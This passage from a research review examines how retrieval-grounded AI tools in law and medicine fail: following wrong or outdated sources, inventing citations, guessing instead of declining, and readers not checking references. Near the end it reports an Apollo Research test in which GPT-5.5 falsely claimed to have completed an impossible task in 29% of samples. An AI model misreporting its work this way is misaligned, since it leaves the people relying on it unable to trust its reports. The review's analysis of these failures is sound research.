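When $a=b$, the change is $a(c-p)$, so retrieval helps only if the passages are right more often than the model is. A stronger model therefore needs better sources, or better judgment of them, meaning a $b$ well above its $a$. In general, retrieval helps if

$$\frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The assumption of independence is doubtful because models and search engines tend to fail on the same obscure questions. The passage is therefore often wrong when the model needs help. But the formula fits some earlier results. Even improved retrieval did not raise GPT-4o's scores on the medical exams where it already scored 86% or more. If every passage is wrong, the formula reduces to a loss of $ap$. Consistent with that, all seven Gemini models in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study did worse with an outdated guideline than with no source.

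### When the passage is wrong

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested how six models handled pages containing wrong answers. They used GPT-4o to write 1,294 questions from source pages on six subjects, including 249 on drug doses from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. Then they altered the answer in each page, for example by multiplying a dose by a factor from 0.1 to 10, and compared each model's answers with and without the page.

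The table covers cases where either the model's unaided answer or the page was right, but not both. The last column uses the formula above with $c=0.8$ to give the unaided accuracy above which retrieval would do harm.

| Model | Followed the page when only the page was right | Followed the page when only the model was right | Kept its own answer when only the model was right | Break-even accuracy |
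|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% | 44% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 49% | 39% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% | 33% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% | 24% | 82% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 53% | 21% | 80% |

Some answers matched neither the page nor the model's earlier answer. These are wrong too, so the last column counts them as losses.

GPT-4o followed correct pages as readily as Claude Opus did, but it also followed twice as many incorrect ones. Llama 3's break-even point equals the assumed accuracy of the pages, so it showed no ability to tell correct pages from incorrect ones.

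The models resisted absurd values better than plausible ones. On the olanzapine question, which comes from this experiment, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a page and kept that answer when the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. It switched to the true maximum, 30 mg, when the page gave that dose, but it also switched to 45 mg. Superseded sources usually contain plausible values, such as 25% for French company tax. The averages in the table include tenfold errors, so they probably understate how often these models would have followed a superseded guideline.

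Newer models can be even more likely to repeat false text they are given. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 trivia questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models may not have known some of the obscure facts, but these three gave the false answer at least 94% of the time on the most famous third of the subjects.

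A bare sentence differs from a retrieved document because a model may take it as something the user wants it to assume. The scoring also matched names in the answer, so it may have miscounted some replies that mentioned the false name only to dispute it. Still, if a model follows nearly all passages, right or wrong, then $a$ and $b$ are both close to 1 and its accuracy with retrieval is about $c$, which depends on the quality of the sources and not on what the model learned in training.

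The results depended on whether the models answered before or after seeing the false sentence. When Jeripity Venkata had them answer first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models followed it less often on famous subjects. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, gave up its answer in 84.6% of cases on obscure subjects and 53.8% on famous ones. This resistance is useful because a model is more likely to be right about a famous fact. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models adopted a page's answer less often when they had assigned their own answer a high probability, and the researchers used those probabilities to improve accuracy.

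The paper also explains why older experiments disagreed. In a 2021 experiment, models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, while in a 2024 experiment they followed it about 96% of the time. The 2021 researchers had replaced a single name and left the rest of the passage describing the original person, which gave the models a clue that it was wrong. The 2024 researchers used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout. A repealed statute or a withdrawn guideline resembles the 2024 passages, because it was written to be accurate throughout.

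Instructions also affect how closely models follow retrieved text. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely only on the document, they nearly always followed the same false sentence. When he told them to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Professional tools often include the instruction to answer only from the supplied text, which discourages the model from inventing things but also from correcting a bad source. Tests such as FACTS Grounding also reward keeping to the supplied text, since an answer that corrects a mistaken document isn't supported by that document.

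Following the retrieved text is often the right policy. In Cymbler and colleagues' tests on old French tax law, models answered 3% of the questions correctly from memory and 98.3% with the right text, so relying less on the text would only have lowered their scores. But for a long-established drug dose, a model's memory may be more reliable than a random web page. No fixed level of trust suits both cases, and a model often has no way to determine whether a rule has changed since its training.

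### Whether larger models and reasoning models are more sceptical

*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested twelve models on contradictory evidence. When the conflict was in prose, nine of the twelve lost more than 40% of their score on one type of question. Models that reason step by step did better than others in most settings, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family. But legal and medical sources are mostly prose, and the reasoning models lost more when the misleading evidence was in prose than when it came from a database of short facts, perhaps because they rely more on prose as they work through a question.

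*MillStone* (2025) describes an older experiment with the opposite result. In this test, built on 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, larger models were more susceptible to conflicts than smaller ones from the same family. The two tests used different models and measures, so they don't settle whether increasing a model's size makes it more sceptical.

*MRAG* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical questions, reports that larger models tended to benefit more from retrieval. If only $p$ rose with model size, the formula would predict the opposite, because a model that already has the answers has less to gain. The larger models were presumably also better at using the passages, with a higher $b$, a lower $a$ or both.

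### When sources disagree with each other

A system that retrieves several passages may find both the right answer and a wrong one. Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to each altered page and found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed the altered page less often. But overall accuracy fell, because the models more often gave an answer that matched neither the page nor their memory.

Models tend to settle such disagreements by the order of the evidence, which is a poor basis for professional work because the order of search results doesn't show which source is in force. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 samples of contradictory evidence and found that they consistently preferred whatever came earlier. *MillStone* found that larger models preferred later evidence. Yang and colleagues also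 found signs of the contradiction in the models' internal activations, so the models seem to detect some disagreements without acting on them. Adjusting the activations improved accuracy without retraining.

Medical research contains many such disagreements. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested how they affect five open models. The models used research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 to answer six questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as how to use it and what its side effects are. The questions came from the headings of patient leaflets from Australia's drug regulator, and the leaflets served as the answer key. The researchers varied whether the models received the abstracts most similar to the question, the most contradictory ones or the least contradictory ones. Contradictions between highly similar abstracts made the answers less accurate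 and less consistent.

A program identified the contradictions by comparing pairs of similar sentences. It may have flagged two studies as contradictory when both were right about different doses or patients, but doctors who read two such abstracts must also work out why they differ.

Results on trivia may not fully carry over to health. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) notes that developers explicitly train models to resist health misinformation. That training probably helps against a page that recommends a well-known quack cure, but it is less likely to help against an outdated guideline, which contains nothing that looks like misinformation.

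### When the passages do not settle the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and two universities, separates failures to use good passages from failures to notice poor ones. It defines a set of passages as sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples.

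Retrieved text made models decline fewer questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the strongest models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Irrelevant text can also override what a model learned in training. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment in which six models abandoned their original answer in more than 60% of cases when given a passage on an unrelated subject. In medicine, Kim and colleagues also found that Llama's answers were over 8% less factual when it cited irrelevant passages than when it cited relevant ones, although the questions with poor search results may also have been harder.

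Joren and colleagues argue against making a system decline whenever its passages are insufficient, because leading models still answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers were lucky yes-or-no guesses, and in others the model filled a gap in the passages from memory. The researchers combined a judgment of whether the passages were sufficient with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline when the combined score fell below a chosen threshold. Among the questions the system did answer, the share answered correctly rose by 2% to 10%. A hospital could set a high threshold and accept more refusals. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, because the retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

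These models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at declining to answer when they should. But the definition counts passages as sufficient even if the answer they support is wrong, which matters in law and medicine. Today's Article 219 would count as sufficient for the question about French tax in 2018, so even a perfect test for sufficiency would allow the model to give today's rate of 25%. The method would do better if the search returned both the old and the new rate without dates, because contradictory passages count as insufficient.

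Declining to answer also inconveniences the user. A lawyer who gets an incomplete answer, as often happened with Ask Practical Law AI, has to do the research another way.

### When the model ignores a passage that is right

Models in *ClashEval* rarely rejected a correct passage outright. When the passage was right and a model's own answer was wrong, the models kept their own answer 4% to 7% of the time and gave a third answer 6% to 17% of the time. Those questions asked for a single figure, year or name, which a model can copy from the passage.

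Models may be more likely to resist retrieved text about facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text persuaded models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Resistance was better predicted by whether a fact changes than by how well known it is. This would be a serious weakness in law and medicine, where changed facts are the main reason for using retrieval. Jeripity Venkata found no link between resistance and how often people had edited a subject's Wikidata entry, but that study used mostly stable facts about films and books.

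The published scores from Bergamaschi and colleagues' medical test allow a rough estimate for current models. When the models received the right edition of a guideline every time, $c$ was 1, so the formula reduces to a gain of $b(1-p)$. On recently changed advice, the seven Gemini models averaged 70.9% without a source and 85.9% with the right edition, which gives

$$b=\frac{0.859-0.709}{1-0.709}\approx 0.52$$

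For cases where American and international advice differ, the same calculation gives 0.43 and 0.45, so the right guideline corrected only about half of the plans that would otherwise have been wrong. For the French tax questions, $b$ is 0.98.

The difference probably comes more from the task than from models resisting the source. A model only has to copy a tax rate, but it has to work out how a guideline applies to a patient. The estimate for $b$ also includes misreadings and grading errors, and it assumes that the source never led a model to a wrong plan when it would have given a right one without it. Still, the estimate suggests that following the right medical source is harder for current models than the trivia experiments imply.

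### Whether readers check the citations

A reader could catch many of these errors by opening the source, but the effort depends on the type of error. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, into which researchers inserted five kinds of citation error. A database lookup can catch two of them, nonexistent cases and wrong case names, but finding the other three requires access to the opinion. A false claim with a working link to a correctly named case is therefore harder to catch than one that cites an invented case.

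Chatbot users rarely open the references they are given. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which participants hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

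Citations also raise trust when they have nothing to do with the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed participants a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the faults, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

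Readers can pay more attention to an answer and still miss its faults. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants who received references spent more time on their first task and clicked more, but invalid links in that task had no significant effect on how much they trusted the answer.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), however, summarises a large preregistered experiment that separated the effects of explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. The paper distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from those that only make it look more authoritative, and a citation can be either. A reader can read the decisive sentence in a few seconds if it is printed beside the claim, but checking a link to a 60-page judgment takes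 much longer. The Stanford researchers suspect that Westlaw's tool dropped the links to overruled cases and kept the claims, which would make its answers harder to verify.

These experiments measured trust in general question answering, where a mistake matters little to the participant. A lawyer who signs a filing or a doctor who writes a prescription has much more reason to check answers and is better at it. But professionals pay for these tools to save time, and reading every cited opinion in full would take much of the time saved. Lawyers also make mistakes without AI, as Vals AI's comparison showed, so the practical measure is how many errors remain after a professional has used the tool and checked its answer.

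Fabricated citations can also enter the collections that tools search, because courts quote them when they reprimand lawyers. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw puts an editor's note near the top of such opinions within a day or two of adding them, warning that they discuss unverified citations. The note helps a lawyer who opens the opinion, but a model may receive only a passage from the middle, without the note.

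### Two false citations in legal work

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a boy accused of raping his sister when he was 11. The written record of the decision referred three times to *R v J*, a supposed 2024 Court of Appeal ruling that does not exist. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a chief Crown prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the false citation went undetected until the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) disclosed the record in October and the boy's lawyers looked for the case.

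The prosecutor told the High Court that she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009, *R v JTB*. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes the judgment of 29 October, in which the court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. The judges asked whether the legal principles in the record were wrong, regardless of the case she had cited for them. The boy's counsel accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the court rejected counsel's criticisms of the others. In the Stanford scheme, this would resemble a correct answer with a bad citation.

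The High Court judgment doesn't mention AI. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the citation may have come from an AI summary shown with web search results. The CPS traced the mistake to online legal research and said one lesson was to rely on trusted sources for case law. It is unclear whether the summary took the false case from a web page or a model invented it. Either way, a search of a case-law database would have exposed the error in April.

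In the second incident, a lawyer relied on a citation check that she only thought had taken place. In August 2026, lawyers for a homeowner suing the insurer State Farm in Los Angeles told the court that they couldn't find cases cited in the company's motions. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that one of State Farm's lawyers confirmed in her own filing that seven citations across eight filings were to cases that didn't exist, and that others had wrong titles or invented quotations. She had used a legal AI tool called Irys, which she believed was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check", but it was not linked to Westlaw. The judge ordered her to pay $999.99, which Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes is one cent below the amount that would have required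 a notice to the state bar.

Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* examines the documentation for Irys, which describes a search of CourtListener, the free database of opinions, and a separate citation checker. The documentation doesn't show which functions the lawyer used or whether the tool searched for cases before it wrote the motions, so the incident is weak evidence about retrieval. It is better evidence about users, because the lawyer had a specific, false belief about what the software had already verified.

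Checking would still have been necessary with a working link to Westlaw. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court, in *U.S. v. Farris*, found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's own AI tool.

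## Which failures shrink as models improve

If the failures of grounded tools are temporary, a better model should reduce all of them even when the documents stay the same. Fan and colleagues came close to testing this in February 2026, when they put the same professional questions to 17 configurations of recent models. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford study. In one, a mechanic on trial for assault wants to call a witness who heard him say, the night before, that he was leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to say whether the court should admit this testimony.

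After each of the first two answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge searches for the cited source, opens web pages and PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each subject except programming and judged five claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims for each model and subject.

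Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole answer. It fails any answer that installs or imports a package that doesn't exist, or calls a function a real package doesn't have.

### Size and generation

The table shows how often models failed without web search. The figures are shares of claims, except in programming, where they are shares of whole answers.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
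|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |

Larger models did better in both families. Going from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 cut the legal rate by 24.5 percentage points and the medical rate by only 2.5. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5, cut the medical rate by another 20 points. All the guidelines behind the questions were public before 2023, well before either model's training data ended, so newer data alone doesn't explain the gain.

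These rates are high partly because the models had to cite sources from memory. Many of the failed claims may be true, since a correct statement about a drug fails if the cited guideline doesn't contain it. Fan and colleagues suggest that the title of a paper or guideline appears many times in the training data because it is repeated across the web, while its details appear only in the full text, which the training data may not include. A model can therefore learn that a guideline exists without learning what it recommends.

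*HalluWorld*, a benchmark from May 2026, also shows newer models making fewer errors, though on artificial tasks set in small grid worlds. On the twelve hardest combinations of task and format, the average hallucination rate was 31.1% for GPT-4o and 17.1% for GPT-5.5. But a lower average doesn't guarantee that a newer model is better at any particular task. On one of the twelve combinations, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 37.5% of the time, compared with only 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

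### What web search changed

Fan's team also tested two of the strongest models with web search switched on.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

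Search removed two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's failures in medicine but only about a quarter in law. GPT-5.2-thinking's failure rate in law rose by two points with search, too little to distinguish from chance.

One reason is probably that search had less to add in law. Well-known American cases appear many times in training data, and without search, both models' hallucination rates in law were about half their rates in medicine or less. The scoring may be another reason, because the instructions require exact page references in legal answers and the judge fails a citation if the year, court or page is wrong. An answer that describes a ruling correctly but gives the wrong page counts as hallucinated. Search may not prevent this error, since free copies of judgments on the web may not show the printed page numbers.

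With search, Opus 4.5 failed on about 30% of claims in every subject except law, where it failed on 33%. Some of these failures may be the judge's errors. In a check on about 120 claims from research answers, the judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. If all of the judge's disagreements with the annotators were supported claims that the judge had wrongly failed, they would account for about 12 of the 30 points.

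For research questions, Fan's team counted reference failures and content failures separately.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed roughly four-fifths of reference failures for both GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5. Content failures fell by less and remained much more common for GPT. GPT more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude more often cited encyclopaedias, which are ordinary web pages. Fan and colleagues think this difference in sources probably explains the gap, so Opus isn't necessarily the better reader. If they are right, a tool that opens PDFs would remove many of GPT's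 content failures without any change to the model. Claude's lower rate would also be less useful to a doctor, who needs the guideline itself.

HalluHard can't show whether models have become better at avoiding superseded sources, because its judge checks only whether the cited source supports the claim. A model that accurately reports Korea's old obesity guideline passes, and the Lexis+ AI answer based on *Reynolds* probably would too. The falling rates are therefore evidence only about invented sources and unsupported claims.

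### More reasoning and longer conversations

Longer reasoning, which vendors often present as a remedy for errors, helped one of two models a lot and the other hardly at all when they answered HalluHard's legal questions without search.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

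Most of GPT-5.2's gain came from adding a little reasoning where there had been none. At high effort and without search, it had a lower failure rate in law than either model had with search. Reasoning didn't help on medical guidelines, where GPT-5.2 failed on 72.7% of claims without it and 74.0% with it. Reasoning can help a model work out which rule of evidence applies, but it can't supply the text of a guideline that the model doesn't remember. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, with average failure rates of 76.8% and 75.8% respectively across the four subjects. On *HalluWorld*'s hardest tasks, reasoning lowered the failure rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about two points each.

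Models write more when they reason more. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort. Its failure rate barely changed, so its longer answers probably contained more bad claims in total, and a lawyer would have to check every claim to find them.

Follow-up questions made the models less reliable in every subject except programming. A model's earlier answers are part of its input for the next one, and it sometimes cites the same bad source again. On research questions, the newer GPT-5.2 made fewer wrong references at the start than GPT-5 but repeated more of them in later turns (34 of 166, compared with 16 of 299). In programming, the failure rate fell over the conversation, apparently because users move from a broad request to a narrow one, such as fixing a single function.

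### Legal agents in China

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, September 2026) tested agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. The agents could search statutes and past cases, look up the exact text of an article, and search the web. A language model then checked each agent's full record of work, including its intermediate steps, for 27 types of error.

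Nineteen of these types are substantive errors, or mistakes about the law or the facts. An agent might cite Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles, or let a local regulation override a national statute. The other eight are process errors, such as searching for case law with a tool for statutes, or reading only the first of five results. The list has no separate type for superseded law, though some of its examples could result from it. For instance, one answer gives the general time limit for civil claims as two years, which was the limit under earlier civil law but is now three.

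The researchers combined five general models with three workflows. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using a tool, Plan-and-Execute writes a plan first, and LawThinker checks the first answer with a separate set of verification tools. They also tested three sizes of LRAS, a family of small models trained for legal search, for a total of 18 systems. The table shows some of them, with size in billions of parameters (B) where known. Density is the average share of error types that a run triggered.

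| System | Runs with a substantive error | Runs with a process error | Substantive density | Process density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawThinker, Qwen3.5-9B | 94.4% | 93.1% | 35.5% | 47.0% |
| LawThinker, Qwen3.5-27B | 89.1% | 86.0% | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| LawThinker, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 62.7% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| LawThinker, GPT-5.4 | 90.0% | 46.2% | 27.9% | 17.2% |
| ReAct, Qwen3.5-9B | 94.4% | 82.3% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
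| ReAct, Qwen3.6-27B | 87.5% | 74.2% | 28.6% | 25.1% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.4 | 90.3% | 60.1% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| LRAS, 4B | 92.2% | 61.4% | 32.4% | 24.9% |
| LRAS, 14B | 90.9% | 58.0% | 31.1% | 23.1% |

The share of runs with a process error ranged from 46% to 93%, depending on both the model and the workflow. GPT-5.4 made a process error in 46% of runs with LawThinker and in 67% with Plan-and-Execute. Specialised training could also make up for a model's smaller size, since the 14B LRAS model made process errors in fewer runs than Qwen3.6-27B did in any workflow. Substantive errors seemed to vary little, and every system made at least one in 87.5% of runs or more.

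Even when agents correctly answered a closed question, such as a multiple-choice question, an average of 68% of their runs contained a substantive legal error, with a range of 61% to 78% across systems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that substantive errors are "largely insensitive to model scale, backbone [the underlying model], or agentic framework".

That conclusion is too strong, because much of the apparent stability comes from the design of the test. A run counts as faulty if it contains even one of 19 types of error. Suppose that all the types applied to every question and occurred independently, each at rate $d$. The share of faulty runs would be

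$$1-(1-d)^{19}$$

If errors were independent, an error rate of 30%, which is typical of these systems, would make 99.9% of runs faulty. Halving the rate to 15% would still leave 95% faulty, and the rate would have to fall below 4% before half the runs had no errors. The observed share of faulty runs is nearer 90% because errors cluster. For example, agents that got a time limit wrong were 2.8 times as likely as chance would predict to get the route of appeal wrong too. Even with clustering, a large drop in errors could leave the share of faulty runs almost unchanged.

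The automated judge may also keep that share high. It agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of the decisions they checked. If it wrongly flagged each of the 19 error types in 5% of error-free runs, independently of the others, it would mark 62% of those runs as faulty. It also counts mistakes in intermediate steps, even if they don't reach the final answer.

The choice of questions is another problem for the finding about correct answers. Six mostly small or older models each tried every closed question four times, and the researchers kept only the questions that all 24 attempts got wrong. This raises error rates for every model. It also removes questions that a weak model answers correctly one time in four and a strong model answers every time, and those questions would have revealed greater reliability. When an agent picks the right option on such a hard question, luck is a more likely explanation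 than usual, so we should expect faulty reasoning behind right answers.

Density is a better measure of progress, and it fell with model size. From Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times as large, substantive density fell in relative terms by 14% in LawThinker, 16% in ReAct and 5% in Plan-and-Execute. In LRAS, it fell by 4% from the smallest model to the largest. Process density fell more in all four, by 20%, 27%, 6% and 7% respectively. Zhou and colleagues note that all their overall measures improved as LRAS grew.

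Larger models make fewer substantive errors, but the gains are small. With ReAct, GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher density of substantive errors than Qwen3.6-27B, a much cheaper open model. Qwen comes from a Chinese company and may have seen more Chinese law in training, so the comparison may reflect training data as well as general ability.

### Reading a document that someone supplies

Developers have made the most visible progress on short, simple documents. Vectara replaced its original summarisation test in 2025 because the leading models had nearly eliminated the errors it could detect, so it could no longer separate them. On the longer, harder replacement, several of the strongest models again had error rates above 10%.

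Trends measured by an automatic detector also depend on the detector, so a score from one can't safely be compared with an earlier score from another. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that Vectara built a new judge, FaithJudge, because of limitations in existing detectors. FaithJudge compares each answer with examples that people have already marked for hallucinations.

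### Declining to answer

Guessing hasn't declined steadily as models have become more capable. AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge in fields including law, health and software engineering, measures how models behave when they don't know an answer. Its hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partly wrong answers}+\text{abstentions}}$$

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer in 85.5% of the cases where it lacked the right one, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The rate was 49.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, even though GPT-5.5 led several rankings of general ability at the time.

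This rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. But a model that knows more can still give more wrong answers overall if it guesses more often. Suppose one model knows 60% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 85% of the rest, while another knows 50% and guesses wrongly on 36% of the rest. The first gives wrong answers to 34% of all questions and the second to 18%.

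The same article reports a similar problem in programming. In a test by the safety organisation Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had completed an impossible task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

Models behave differently when the missing information should be in a document in front of them. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, tested models with 204 questions about measures that a long document did not contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time, compared with 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. AA-Omniscience ranked the two companies in the opposite order, although the Claude versions differ. A model that guesses freely from memory can evidently be very good at noticing that a document lacks an answer. This is a clear improvement for grounded tools, since the leading models of 2024 often answered wrongly when the passages they were given were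 insufficient.

But a missing figure is easier to notice than a missing legal exception. Fan and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked models about obscure works of art and research papers, some real and some invented. The models tended to decline to answer about the invented items and to guess about the real ones. They suggest that training leaves faint traces of real items in a model, enough to prompt a guess. Superseded law leaves much stronger traces because it was once the right answer.

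### What is known about the newest models

The newest models in HalluHard date from December 2025, and the legal agents that Vals AI tested date from the first half of 2026. None of these professional tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. The earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on Dilmegani's test, but it worked as an agent, so the score reflects its tools as well as the model.

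Companies' own reports don't fill the gap. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found "barely any details about the evaluation" behind OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, including how many questions it contained. OpenAI also said most of its evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and set-up, so a small gain between releases may not reflect a real improvement.

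Current models probably fail less often than the HalluHard figures suggest. GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 in every subject within four months, and developers have released several generations since. But the choice of source still matters, because the Gemini models that Bergamaschi's team tested improved much more with the right edition of a guideline than with web search.

### Model, search or data

The tests of dated law come closest to separating the effect of the model from that of the data. The French tax scores depended almost entirely on the data, but both mattered on the German questions. Replacing web search with an embedding search of dated law raised the German scores by 10 to 26 points, depending on the model. With the embedding search, replacing DeepSeek v3.2 with Claude Opus 4.5 raised them by 29 points.

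The table applies the same distinction to each failure. The confidence ratings are judgments about the direction of the trend for current professional tools, based partly on how closely each test resembles professional work.

| Failure | Trend | Main evidence | Confidence | Where the gain came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misidentifying a source | Falling fast | With search, reference failures fell from 28–39% to 6–7% in Fan and colleagues' research questions | High | Mostly search |
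| Missing a source that the collection holds | Falling when an agent can tell that its search failed, but otherwise uncertain | Better queries and filters found more relevant medical passages, but extra searching did not reliably help legal agents | Moderate | Search, and models that write better queries |
| Using a superseded or inapplicable source | Little change without dates and other status signals | The French and German tests of dated law, and the Gemini models' results with old guidelines | High where the question states the date, moderate elsewhere | Mostly data |
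| Misreading a source or adding to it | Falling slowly, with large differences between tasks | Substantive density fell by 4–16% with size in Zhou and colleagues' tests, and content failures remained at 30–52% with search in HalluHard | Moderate | The model, and tools that open full documents |
| Answering when the sources are silent | Falling for facts missing from a supplied document, but uneven when models rely on memory | GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time in Dilmegani's test but had an 85.5% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | Moderate | The model, probably through training to decline |
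| Repeating a source that is wrong | No clear fall | Three models from 2025 and 2026 repeated a false sentence at least 97% of the time | Moderate | No clear gain yet |
| Readers trusting a citation without opening it | Unknown | Users opened few references, but the experiments don't track the same behaviour over time | Low | No measured gain |
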